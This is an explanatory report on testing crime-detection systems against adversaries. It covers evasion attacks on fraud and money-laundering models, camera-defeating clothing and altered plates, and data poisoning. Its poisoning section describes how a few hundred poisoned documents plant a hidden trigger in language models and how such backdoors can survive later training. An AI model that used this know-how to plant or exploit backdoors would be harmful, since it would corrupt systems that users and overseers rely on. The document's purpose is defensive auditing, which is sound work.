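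The absence of a pile-up also doesn't rule out laundering, since a launderer who keeps every payment far below the threshold doesn't create one. Jensen and colleagues say the finding cannot prove that the bank's controls are effective, and Jensen was affiliated with the bank. Still, the test is unusually practical because it needs only payment amounts and the threshold, the code is free, and a bank or supervisor can repeat it regularly. Jensen and colleagues recommend also running simulations with the bank's own figures to find out how much smurfing the test would miss.

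### Attacks on card-fraud models

Laboratory attacks can test changes that nobody has yet seen offenders make. The dispute over what counts as a realistic attacker applies here too, so interpreting each result requires considering what the attacker knew and could change.

Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack that starts without any payment data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with an accepted payment as its reward. The attacker can set some payment details, such as the amount. He knows others, such as the card number, but can't change them, and he neither knows nor controls the history of the card or the payment terminal. He has a general idea of how the detection system works but doesn't know the trained model's settings. Every test is an attempted fraud, and he may lose the card if the payment is refused. But his payments don't have to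 look normal to a person, since investigators see only the few that the system flags.

The researchers tried the attack on simulated card payments, against a random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote) and a neural network. Both had a second check that rejected extreme values. The two models caught almost the same share of unaltered fraud, 82% and 81%. The table shows the average share of the attacker's payments that got through.

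| Model | What the attacker controls | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All features, including history | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest | Only the payment's own details | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | All features, including history | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | Only the payment's own details | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The two models' recall was too similar for an auditor to choose between them on that measure alone. When the attacker couldn't change the payment history, the random forest let through little more fraud than the 18% it missed without an attack, while the neural network let through nearly all of it. A simpler attack, which imitated the statistics of genuine payments, succeeded only 33% of the time against the neural network under the same conditions, so a test using only that attack would have made the network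 look much safer than it was.

The random forest did less well on real card payments from 2013. With three-quarters of the features outside the attacker's control, it let through 64% to 69% of his payments across 4,000 attempts, compared with about 96% for the neural network. The dataset's owners had transformed its features to protect confidentiality, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker could control. The result shows that limiting his control helps, but a bank can't use it to decide which real features to rely on.

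The datasets also contained equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, which makes the models hard to compare with those that banks use. On the simulated data, the random forest's precision of 95% implies that it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At that rate, the million payments in the earlier example would produce about 43,000 false alerts. A bank would probably have to raise the threshold for flagging a payment, which would let more fraud through even without an attack.

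Lunghi and colleagues do not consider their attack an immediate threat. It doesn't handle categorical features, and a real system might limit how often someone can try. Against the random forest, an attacker who controlled only the payment's own details would also have had about 228 of his first 300 attempts refused while learning, so he would need a large supply of stolen cards.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, gave their attacker much more knowledge. They used the same 2013 data, which cover 284,807 payments over two days, 492 of them fraudulent. Their main target was logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to estimate the probability of fraud. The attacker had white-box access and used gradients to alter frauds that the model had caught. Recall fell from 92% to 56%, while accuracy stayed at 99%.

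A random forest trained on the same data also missed 34 of the 36 successful cases. This suggests that a second model may add little protection if it is trained on the same data. The result is weaker evidence about what an outsider could do, because an outsider would first need similar data to train a copy of the bank's model.

The larger problem is that a thief may be unable to make these changes to a real payment. The attack changed the transformed features directly, and each of these combines several original features. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, it also lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. A thief could easily do that, but he has no direct way to move the 28 transformed features by the same 2.2 units. Nobody except the data's owners can check whether a payment with the resulting values could exist. The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to such changes,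 but not whether a thief could exploit this.

Company accounts show how much these links between features can matter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) worked with accountants and a lawyer to determine how a struggling firm could falsify its annual report. The firm wants to raise its reported earnings and lower its score on a widely used fraud model, but the totals in its accounts must still balance. In about half of cases, it could both inflate earnings by 100–200% and cut its fraud score by 15%. In the other half, the need for consistency limited it to one of the two, even though a firm writes every figure itself and so has far more control than a card thief.

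Both card studies relied on data more than a decade old, and offenders have had since 2013 to change their methods. A bank should therefore treat the percentages as a reason to run its own test, not as an estimate of its current weakness. Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to a Nilson Report figure cited in *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing fraud models under attack.

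### Rerouting money through a laundering network

Models that detect money laundering often look at how money moves between accounts, since a single transfer may look ordinary. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, 2026) studies graph neural networks, which combine information about an account or transfer with information about those connected to it. Its models also keep repeated transfers between the same two accounts separate. In the study, the attacker has white-box access to the models and can change who receives a transfer, but not who sends it.

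They measured detection by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Lowering a model's threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, and the curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. Suppose a model ranks ten transfers by suspicion and puts the two illicit ones first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first illicit transfer and 2/4 at the second. The average of these, 75%, is a common estimate of the area. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of transfers that are illicit. Unlike accuracy, PR-AUC isn't high just because most transfers are legitimate.

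The first experiment used artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transfers. The model had to recognise 11 patterns, many of which resemble ways of moving illicit money. When the attacker could reroute 10% of all transfers, average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80%. After adversarial training (training on manipulated examples), average PR-AUC was about 88% under the same attack and about 99% without an attack. Training against an attack on 0.5% of transfers provided most of the benefit. Detection of some patterns fell from almost perfect to below 60% while others held up much better, so an auditor should ask for results by type of crime, not only an average.

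The test's setup may explain part of this fall. Heijmans and colleagues define the attack by comparing the model's answers for the altered network with the labels of the original one. If rerouting a transfer breaks up a pattern, the model could correctly stop reporting it and still be marked wrong.

The second experiment avoids this problem and is more relevant to banks. It used two simulated datasets from IBM, one with about 5 million transfers, 0.10% of them illicit, and one with about 7 million, 0.05% of them illicit. The attacker could reroute only illicit transfers, and only to accounts already involved in laundering, so a rerouted transfer remained illicit. The attacker couldn't add transfers or change amounts or times.

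Under these rules, rerouting up to 5% of the illicit transfers reduced PR-AUC by less than 5%, and rerouting half of them reduced it by up to a fifth. These reductions are relative to the starting score, so a reduction of a fifth would take a model from 60% to 48%. The fall from 99% to 80% in the first experiment, by contrast, was 19 percentage points. The test portion of the smaller dataset had 1,611 illicit transfers, so the attacker would have had to reroute about 80 of them to reach 5% and about 800 to reach 50%.

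Random rerouting under the same rules did much less damage, so most of the attacker's success came from knowing which transfers to reroute and where. Adversarial training with a strong enough attack reduced the damage to about what random rerouting did to a model without adversarial training. The choice of model also mattered. When the attacker rerouted half the illicit transfers, a second model lost only about 3% of its PR-AUC on one dataset but about 24% on the other.

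Heijmans and colleagues also let the attacker reroute anyone's transfers to any account. Changing 10% of all transfers this way cut PR-AUC by between 39% and 70%. But random changes on the same scale cut it by 19–64%, and no launderer could redirect thousands of honest customers' payments, so the drops reflect the unrealistic rules more than the attack.

Even the stricter rules let the attacker use every account that ever sends or receives an illicit transfer, 6,357 of them in the smaller dataset. This treats all the launderers as one organisation and assumes that everyone who receives dirty money will cooperate. A real gang would control only some of those accounts and would have to pay or deceive people to get more. The experiment didn't include the cost of rerouting, so it can't show whether hiding this way would be worthwhile.

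### What a bank still has to test for itself

White-box experiments don't show whether an offender could find the damaging changes without full knowledge of the model. In the Delft study, the results for random rerouting and for the optimised attack give a rough range for the damage real launderers might do, but the experiments can't show where in that range launderers would fall. An offender who also altered amounts and timing might do more damage than either method.

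Simulated data have a different weakness because their designers decided what laundering looks like. A model may do well because it has learned the designers' patterns, and an attack may succeed because it avoids them. To make simulated laundering less predictable, *TransXion* (2026) uses a program that edits illicit transfers to get them past a trained model. The edited transfers are harder to detect, but perhaps only for that model, and real launderers may do something else. Simulated data also come with every illicit transfer labelled, whereas a bank knows only about the laundering that someone has found.

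A bank also can't tell from PR-AUC how many crimes it will catch at the one threshold it uses, because PR-AUC covers every possible threshold. If reviewers can handle 10,890 alerts, the bank needs to know how many crimes are among those alerts before and after an attack. PR-AUC could fall by a fifth while recall at the bank's threshold barely changes, or fall only slightly while many crimes drop just below that threshold. For the same reason, a change in PR-AUC can't be used in the cost formula, which requires a change in the probability of detection.

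A bank can fill some of these gaps with its own records. The tester takes recent confirmed frauds that the model has not trained on and changes only what an offender could change. Every linked figure has to be recalculated too, so that a smaller payment, for example, also reduces the card's total for the day. The tester then scores the altered cases on a copy of the system, using the threshold in force. Here is how the results might look for 500 frauds (the numbers are invented):

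| Version of the test | Frauds flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 450 | 90% |
| Random changes | 430 | 86% |
| Changes chosen by fraud investigators | 300 | 60% |
| Changes chosen with full access to the model | 200 | 40% |

In this example, the bank should worry most about the third row, because reaching 60% took only knowledge of fraud, which many offenders have. The fourth row shows how much worse the results could be if the model leaked. With 500 cases, chance could move the 60% figure by about four percentage points either way. The margin is wider with fewer cases, so a bank with only 50 confirmed frauds shouldn't read much into small differences.

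This test has its own bias, because confirmed frauds are the ones that somebody noticed. If the model found most of them, recall on unaltered cases will look too high. The tester should therefore give separate results for frauds that the model missed but cardholders later reported. Those offenders had already evaded the system, and their payments show which changes to try on the other cases. Laundering produces few such reports, so the bank has to look for missed cases elsewhere, such as in police requests about customers its system never flagged.

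## Testing cameras, number-plate readers and face recognition

Testing a camera system takes more work than testing a bank's payment system. The bank can edit a stored payment and score it again, but a camera captures an adversary's changes through a lens, in real light and weather, before a model scores them. Editing a photograph is a reasonable first test, but it often exaggerates what someone could achieve in the street.

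### How a pattern misleads an image model

The model receives a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. An object detector turns these numbers into confidence scores for different parts of the picture, and reports a person or a car only where the score passes a threshold. An adversary can therefore hide a person or car from the detector by pushing the score below the threshold, even if the person or car is still visible in the picture.

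A toy model (with invented numbers) shows how small changes can do this. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Consider a simple detector that scores a 10,000-pixel image by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adding the results. An adversary who knows the weights can darken each pixel with a positive weight by 0.001 and brighten the others by the same amount. The changes are too small to notice, but together they lower the score by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5, for example from 0.7 to 0.2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.005. Real detectors are far more complicated, but an adversary with full access can use gradients to find which changes lower the score in much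 the same way.

Other patterns are obvious to people but still fool detectors. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert has designed a loud Hawaiian shirt that hides its wearer from a common open-source detector. In PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* (2026), he explains that such models have only learned what people statistically look like, such as the outline of a head and shoulders. Strong colours and overlapping shapes break up that outline. Unlike a passer-by, the model cannot infer from the shirt that someone is wearing it. Koebler (2026) reports watching the shirt in action in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, so it works at least sometimes outside the studio.

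### Why the effect weakens in the street

The invisible changes in the toy example would probably not survive being printed and filmed, because ink, camera noise and image compression all alter brightness by more than 0.001. Physical patterns therefore have to be bold, and even bold ones lose detail with distance. With the same lens, a pattern 200 pixels wide at 5 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 50 metres.

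Angle, light and movement also make it harder to hide from a detector. An engineer at the American contractor Two Six Technologies used a simulation to decide where to put coloured tape on a person to hide them. The tape always faced the camera in the simulation, but on a real body it followed the curves and fell into shadow. Clothing also wrinkles as its wearer walks. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* describes an early experiment in which researchers allowed for this by learning a pattern from videos of people moving. They printed the pattern on a shirt and filmed ten new videos. The shirt got past object detection 63% of the time, which was a good result for research, but its wearer would still have been detected more than a third of the time.

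Test results also depend on the detection model. A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* wore garments that easily evaded the detector in a home surveillance camera but failed against a program that recognises human poses, probably because the two rely on different features of the picture. A test against one camera is therefore weak evidence about another, and a software update can change the result for the same camera.

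### What noRecognition tested

The largest recent attempt to close the gap is noRecognition, a project by the Kansas City security researcher Bill Swearingen. He presented it in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. His program uses reinforcement learning to alter a pattern whenever the detection software still recognises the subject.

According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the project ran 31.7 million tests against 11 models. News reports often mistakenly refer to 31 million patterns. All the tests were digital, with simulated printing and filming, and used white-box access to the models.

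hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blogger's summary of the project's research page, describes some careful choices in the scoring:

- The project scored patterns on people whose images it had not used to design them.
- It varied the camera's angle and height and the person's pose, and reported the worst angle instead of the most flattering one.
- It compared each pattern with a plain black garment covering the same area, since covering part of a body can lower the score whatever the pattern. If black hid the wearer in 10% of cases and the pattern did so in 65%, the project would credit the pattern with 55 percentage points.

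The most relevant result comes from a person detector that Swearingen extracted from a real surveillance camera. The best pattern hid its wearer from the detector in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). The same measure reached 90% on a widely used open-source detector, so the choice of model again made a large difference. The blogger doesn't give the figure for a black garment for either result, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern.

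TechSpot reports that Swearingen's program has produced patterns that defeat all 11 models. At least one pattern defeats each model, but no single pattern defeats them all. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, Swearingen calls beating a single model "a solved problem" and says he is still looking for a pattern that works across many. A universal pattern would be much more useful to an offender, because someone walking through a city passes cameras from several makers and usually can't tell which model each one runs.

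In the street test, Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera, which recorded it but reportedly did not classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) points out that this was a single test. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt can't rule out a true success rate as low as 5%. Thirty successes in a row, under varied conditions, would rule out anything below about 90%. A pass by the same car without its wrap would also have helped as a comparison, but neither Carscoops nor TechSpot mentions one.

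The car result also doesn't confirm the 61.7% figure, which was for people in printed garments. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* adds that nobody has published the camera's raw logs, a complete video or an independent audit. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but notes "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". That seems fair, because the project has shown that a determined individual can find weaknesses in current detectors, but not how often a wearer would escape detection by a camera in real use.

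Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their models on them. This secrecy makes sense for someone trying to beat the cameras, but it also prevents others from checking his claims. He also has a financial interest. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for noRecognition clothing by 4 September.

Working cameras also differ from a simulation in that they take many pictures, which is an advantage. Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) reports an analysis by Wired and 404 Media of one camera's logs, which covered more than 50,000 vehicles and 1.6 million images, or roughly 32 images per vehicle. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 62% of single images. If ten images were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all of them would be 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%. Images taken a moment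 apart are very similar, so the true chance is between 0.8% and 62%. Only a physical test can narrow that range, and it should score each walk past the camera as a whole instead of scoring each image separately.

### Disguises and face recognition

A shirt that defeats a person detector may do nothing against face recognition. A face recognition system finds a face, turns it into a set of numbers, and compares those numbers with the faces on a watchlist. An adversary can attack any of these steps, but clothing below the neck usually affects none of them.

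In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used printed spectacle frames to make face recognition models fail to recognise the wearer or mistake him for a specific other person. The researchers knew the models in detail, and in the physical tests the models had to distinguish between only a small group of people. The experiment showed that the attack was possible, but it provides little evidence about whether it would work against a current police system with a long watchlist.

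In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey developed CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair meant to defeat face detection, but Assodigitale reports that he now warns those looks no longer work. Researchers have since designed facial patterns that mislead current recognition models in simulation, but these have yet to be tested on the street. noRecognition's 11 models include four face detectors and two face recognition models, but its headline figures of 61.7% and 90% are both for person detectors, so they aren't evidence about faces.

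How well a disguise works also depends on the setting. Uses of face recognition range from unlocking a phone to border control (Petrelli et al., 2026). A border officer can tell a traveller to take off his glasses, but a camera van in a shopping street films people in whatever they are wearing. The same software may therefore perform much worse in a crowd than a vendor's results from a border gate suggest.

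Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) raises the concern that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and says there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. A defender should demand the same testing from a vendor who claims that a system withstands disguises.

### False plates and covered faces

Most people who want to avoid a camera don't need machine learning. A mask or scarf can hide too much of a face for a recognition system to match it, and a driver can cover a plate or fit a false one. Gizmodo reports that plate sprays and covers, which are almost always illegal, are still the most common suggestions in privacy forums. The table compares these methods with printed patterns, based on judgements about typical cases.

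| Method | What the adversary must know | Would an officer notice? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered face | Nothing | Yes, though it may be lawful | No match |
| Covered or treated plate | Nothing | Often | No reading, or a wrong one |
| Cloned plate | The number of a similar car | Rarely | A correct reading of the wrong car's number |
| Printed pattern | Ideally, the model | Yes | No person or car detected |

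By the cost formula used earlier for payments, simple methods are usually the better choice for offenders, because they cost little and don't depend on which model a camera runs. A patterned car also attracts attention, and drivers and officers are likely to remember it. Subtler patterns would be more attractive to offenders. Carscoops mentions a journalist, Benn Jordan, who showed that a small alteration could make a plate unreadable to software while people could still read it. That kind of alteration deserves more attention from testers than the Yaris.

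A cloned plate copies the number of a real vehicle, often one of the same make and colour. The camera can read the plate correctly and still identify the wrong car, so a more accurate reader doesn't help. The operator has to check the reading against other information. Comparing the car in the picture with the make and colour on the register catches careless cloners. The operator can also check whether the car could have travelled between cameras in the time recorded. If cameras 60 miles apart read the same number within 20 minutes, the car would have had to average at least 180 miles an hour, so either two cars share the number or one camera misread a plate. This check works only if both cars pass cameras at about the same time, so it misses a clone while the real car is kept in a garage.

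How often plates are cloned is hard to establish for the same reason. A cloned plate produces an ordinary-looking record, and it is often discovered only when the real owner receives someone else's fine. A count of complaints will therefore miss clones that never led to a fine, and a count of unreadable plates will include those affected by dirt, damage or bad weather. Neither count shows who is responsible, since someone avoiding a toll and someone driving to a burglary may buy the same false plate.

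### Privacy and crime

People who hide from cameras don't see it the way the police do. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes people trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns as the backlash against Flock grows. Swearingen told TechCrunch, as TechSpot reports, that privacy is "a fundamental right" and that he wants people to be able to opt out of tracking. He had felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the protesters. Reason's *Privacy-Friendly Fashion for a Surveillance-State Age* gives the example of protesters in Hong Kong, who could be in danger if hostile officials recognised them. On this view, mass surveillance records everyone to find a few offenders, and a person who has done nothing wrong has no duty to help it.

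Schneier on Security quotes one commentator, Bell, who doubts that such clothing designs are reliable but values them as a visible sign of resistance.

The argument for the police is that a pattern works whatever the wearer's motive. One that protects a protester would also protect a man following his former wife, and the seller can't control which of them buys it. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an Israeli news report on noRecognition, raises the same concern about offenders and hostile groups at sensitive sites. The police case is stronger for number plates. A plate, unlike a face, exists so that others can identify the vehicle, and a driver who hides one also escapes responsibility for a collision.

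The law in some places already draws roughly this line. According to Centrum.cz, Czech law does not directly ban covering a car's body in such a pattern, though the owner must register a change of colour within ten days. It does forbid covering a plate or making it harder to read. European Union law also restricts part of what privacy advocates object to. Since February 2025 it has prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions, as Assodigitale notes.

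Motive makes no difference to whether a test counts a detection as missed, but it matters a great deal in deciding how to respond. If an operator treated camouflage as a sign of guilt and raised an alert whenever someone wore it, most alerts would probably concern people who simply dislike cameras, since more than a thousand people paid for one brand in a month and serious offenders are rare. An altered plate is better grounds for a stop because it is usually an offence in itself.

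### A test protocol for cameras

A tester first chooses the conditions that vary most at the operator's sites. For example, three distances, three angles, two kinds of light and two speeds give 36 combinations. With ten passes for each, every version of the test needs 360 passes. The tester should use the camera, software version and alert threshold that are in service, and should work on private land or with permission where the law requires it.

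Testers should compare each alteration with the unaltered car or person and with a plain covering of the same size, as in noRecognition's black-garment control. Cameras also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them, and without the unaltered comparison a tester could easily blame those mistakes on a disguise. The camera logs that Blaze Media describes showed the software cropping bumper stickers, dealers' frames and a flag patch on a motorcycle as if they were plates, and thousands of failures to save an image. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that the town of Roseville, California, said its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, a figure so low that an auditor should ask what counted as a correct reading.

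Here is how the results might look for a plate reader and a wrapped car (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Correct readings | No reading | Wrong reading | Correct at the worst angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered car | 342 (95%) | 14 | 4 | 88% |
| Plain wrap | 324 (90%) | 30 | 6 | 80% |
| Patterned wrap | 216 (60%) | 90 | 54 | 31% |

The share of correct readings falls by 35 percentage points between the first row and the last, but 5 of those points come from wrapping the car at all. The pattern accounts for the other 30, which correspond to 60 extra missing readings and 48 extra wrong ones. Missing and wrong readings need to be reported separately because they harm different people. Both let a wanted car go by, but a wrong reading also places some other driver at the scene. The wrong number is unlikely to be on a watchlist and set off an alert, but the false journey stays in the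 records for as long as the police keep them.

The last column matters because an offender who knows where a camera stands may be able to choose the angle from which he approaches it. "Worst" here means the angle at which the operator's system performs worst. noRecognition uses the word for the angle at which the wearer is most likely to be detected, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

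Testing face recognition requires two groups of volunteers. The tester puts the first group's pictures on a test watchlist and counts how often the system misses them, with and without a disguise. The second group is not on the list, so any match is wrong. This group has to be much larger, because wrong matches are rare per person but add up over millions of faces. If 1,000 people pass without a wrong match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 wrong matches per million people scanned. The tester should record the system's matches before an officer reviews them, and record the officer's decisions separately, so that the officer's corrections don't hide the system's errors.

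Both groups should include people of different ages, builds and skin colours, and the tester should report the results broken down by these traits, since an average can hide a disguise that works well for some wearers. The tester learns more from one pass by each of ten volunteers than from ten passes by one volunteer. The tester should keep the raw images, scores and alert logs so that someone else can check the count and repeat the test after the next software update.

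## Checking training data, feedback and crime records for corruption

The tests described so far alter the inputs to a trained model, whereas poisoning corrupts the data the model learns from. An adversary who gets false records into the training data may not need to disguise his later crimes, because the next version of the model has learned to treat them as ordinary. The false records can also damage the model each time it is retrained, until someone finds and removes them.

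### How false records move the boundary

Suppose a bank's model uses only the size of a payment to detect fraud. Its decision boundary, the line between what it flags and what it lets through, is halfway between the average ordinary payment and the average fraud. If ten ordinary payments average £30 and the known frauds average £90, the model flags anything above £60.

An adversary now makes five payments of £57 that nobody will dispute. The model passes them, and they enter the training data as ordinary. At the next retraining, the average ordinary payment is (10 × £30 + 5 × £57)/15 = £39, and the boundary moves to £64.50. A fraud of £63, which the old model would have flagged, now passes. Five more undisputed payments, this time of £63, would then push the boundary to £67.50.

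The second step is smaller than the first because the adversary has more ordinary payments to outweigh. Added to a million payments, five would make no measurable difference. An adversary therefore does best when the model learns from few examples, and in the extreme case one false record is enough. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, trained a simple classifier on 25 examples of each class. They then added a single malicious example, chosen with full knowledge of the model, and the boundary between the classes shifted noticeably. The false example did most damage when it was as far from the genuine ones as the experiment allowed, which also made it conspicuous.

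### General damage and hidden triggers

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, reports an experiment on insurance claims in which changing 5% of the labels at random cut recall from 88% to 47%. When crime is rare, random changes on this scale are easy to notice. In the earlier example of a million payments with 1,000 frauds, changing 5% of the labels would turn 50 frauds into ordinary payments and 49,950 ordinary payments into frauds, so the bank's recorded fraud would rise about fifty-fold. A careless labelling process or an insider with bulk access could cause this kind of damage, but a card thief probably couldn't.

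Selective poisoning does not change a model's overall performance. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts labels so that the lender's next model approves his application. He must know the type of model the lender uses, but not how the lender trains it.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is more flexible, because anyone who knows it can use it for whichever cases he chooses. The adversary plants records that pair an unusual feature with the answer he wants, and the model learns to give that answer whenever the feature appears. A poisoned fraud model might score every payment normally except those with a particular reference, which it would pass.

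The usual test on held-back cases won't find a backdoor, because those cases don't contain the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore measures backdoors separately, using the attack success rate, the share of triggered cases that get the adversary's chosen answer. A defender can calculate it only for triggers that someone has already thought of.

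### False votes in spam filtering

Spam filtering has the best-documented history of poisoning by the people it is meant to stop. Hutchings and colleagues observe that because users' votes train the filter, "spam" comes to mean whatever users don't want in their inbox that day rather than bulk unsolicited email. Spammers exploit this by casting false votes on their own mail.

Suppose a provider retrains its spam filter on 10,000 votes, of which 200 concern one sender. Genuine users cast 100 of those 200, 90 of them for "spam". The sender cast the other 100, all for "not spam". His false votes are 1% of the total, so a check on the whole dataset could easily miss them. But they are half of the votes about him, and they cut the share of "spam" votes from 90% to 45%. A filter that blocks a sender when most votes about him are for "spam" would now let his mail through.

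If *s* out of *n* genuine votes are for "spam", the sender needs more than 2*s* − *n* false votes to bring the spam share below half. He needs 81 if 90 of 100 genuine votes are for "spam", but 4,001 if 4,500 of 5,000 are. Rare categories take few false labels to corrupt because they contain few honest ones.

The same applies to rare crimes. A bank may have a million labelled payments but only 40 confirmed cases of one kind of money laundering. An insider who relabels 20 of those cases as harmless changes only 0.002% of the labels but removes half of the model's examples of that crime.

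The second model that email providers built to catch false votes could use evidence that isn't in an email's content, such as a group of accounts that always vote together. It also needs its own correctly labelled examples, and spammers can adapt to it too. Hutchings and colleagues give no figures for the method, so it is hard to say how many false votes it misses.

Honest users can also corrupt the data. If a few people report boarding passes or electricity bills as spam, the filter could start blocking such mail for everyone, so providers exempt it from user reports. A crime detection system could have a similar exemption. For example, it could keep flagging payments to sanctioned accounts no matter how often reviewers dismiss the alerts.

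### Poisoned documents and language models

Percentages are even more misleading for language models, which train on billions of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They then tested whether the trained model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text without it.

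The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not reliably on any of them with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, but the extra clean text didn't protect it. The researchers also found that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference in fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training.

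The spam example suggests a reason. Honest votes contradict a spammer's false ones, but clean documents don't contradict the poisoned ones because they don't contain the trigger phrase. The poisoned documents are therefore the only data about the trigger, even though they are a tiny share of the total.

The study tested no police system or crime classifier, so it doesn't show that 250 false records would corrupt one. Its main experiments used simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German. An offender would want a model that overlooks evidence about him but summarises everything else correctly. In its account of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to plant. It also considers access the attacker's main difficulty, because he has to get his documents into the training data before their number matters.

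Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a trigger would survive the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since found that a trigger can survive later training on clean data in two small models when 0.1% of the original training data is poisoned. An auditor should therefore not assume a model is safe because only a tiny fraction of its training data may be poisoned, and a police force that buys a language model should ask the vendor how it checked the sources of that data.

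### Crime-location forecasts

Forecasts of where crime will happen are unusually exposed to manipulation because anyone can report a crime, the police produce many of the records themselves, and an offender can change the pattern just by going somewhere else.

Mukhopadhyay, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spatial-Temporal Incident Prediction*, tried to allow for offenders who move. They divided an area into square cells and assumed that an offender who sees the forecast will shift to a neighbouring cell where it predicts less crime. The police commit to a forecast first and the offenders respond, so the police look for the settings *θ* that do best after the offenders have made the most damaging set of moves, *s*:

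max over *θ* of [ min over *s* of Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ(*s*); *θ*) ].

Here *x*ᵢ(*s*) is what happened in observation *i* after the offenders moved, and *f* is the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to that outcome. If a forecast spreads some probability over nearby cells, *f* falls less when crimes shift into them.

The researchers used four years of poaching reports from a national park in Uganda and 2,184 burglaries from part of Tennessee. When they moved the incidents in the test data according to their own rules, the robust forecasts fitted the altered data better than standard ones. This shows that the method works against the movement it was designed for, but not that poachers or burglars move this way, because nobody observed offenders respond to a forecast.

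Robustness also has drawbacks. In the busiest cells, the most robust forecast predicted about 0.04 fewer burglaries per hour than the standard one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat this difference as small, but it amounts to nearly one burglary a day in each of those cells, and their data average only about ten a day for the whole area. If the model assumes that offenders will travel several cells, the forecast spreads until it shows crime almost everywhere, which doesn't help in planning patrols. Wider patrols also bring more people into contact with the police, which the researchers point out.

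Unreported crimes distort forecasts. Ferguson cites a US Justice Department finding that half of crimes with victims go unreported, and adds that communities frustrated with the police may report less. Suppose districts A and B have equal amounts of crime, but the records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B because people in B report fewer. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models one officer who chooses a district at random each day, with odds proportional to each district's recorded crimes. With these numbers, he visits A on about 60 days in 100. If he discovers a crime on half of his visits to either district, he adds about 30 records for A and 20 for B. The totals are then about 90 and 60, the same 60:40 split, so the new records have not corrected the error.

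If A really had slightly more crime than B, the outcome would be worse. A's share of the records would keep growing until nearly every patrol went there, because in this model a district without officers adds nothing to the data.

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. Ferguson considers this argument in defence of PredPol, a forecasting company that used reported crimes rather than arrests. He accepts that reported crimes are less biased than arrests, but notes that the two overlap. When a patrol catches someone breaking into a car, the incident is recorded as both an arrest and a crime, but only because a patrol was there. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates policing in Baltimore and runs forecasts first on detected crimes alone, then with residents also reporting crimes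 at a probability of 0.4. An auditor can make the same comparison with a real force's data if the records show how each crime came to light.

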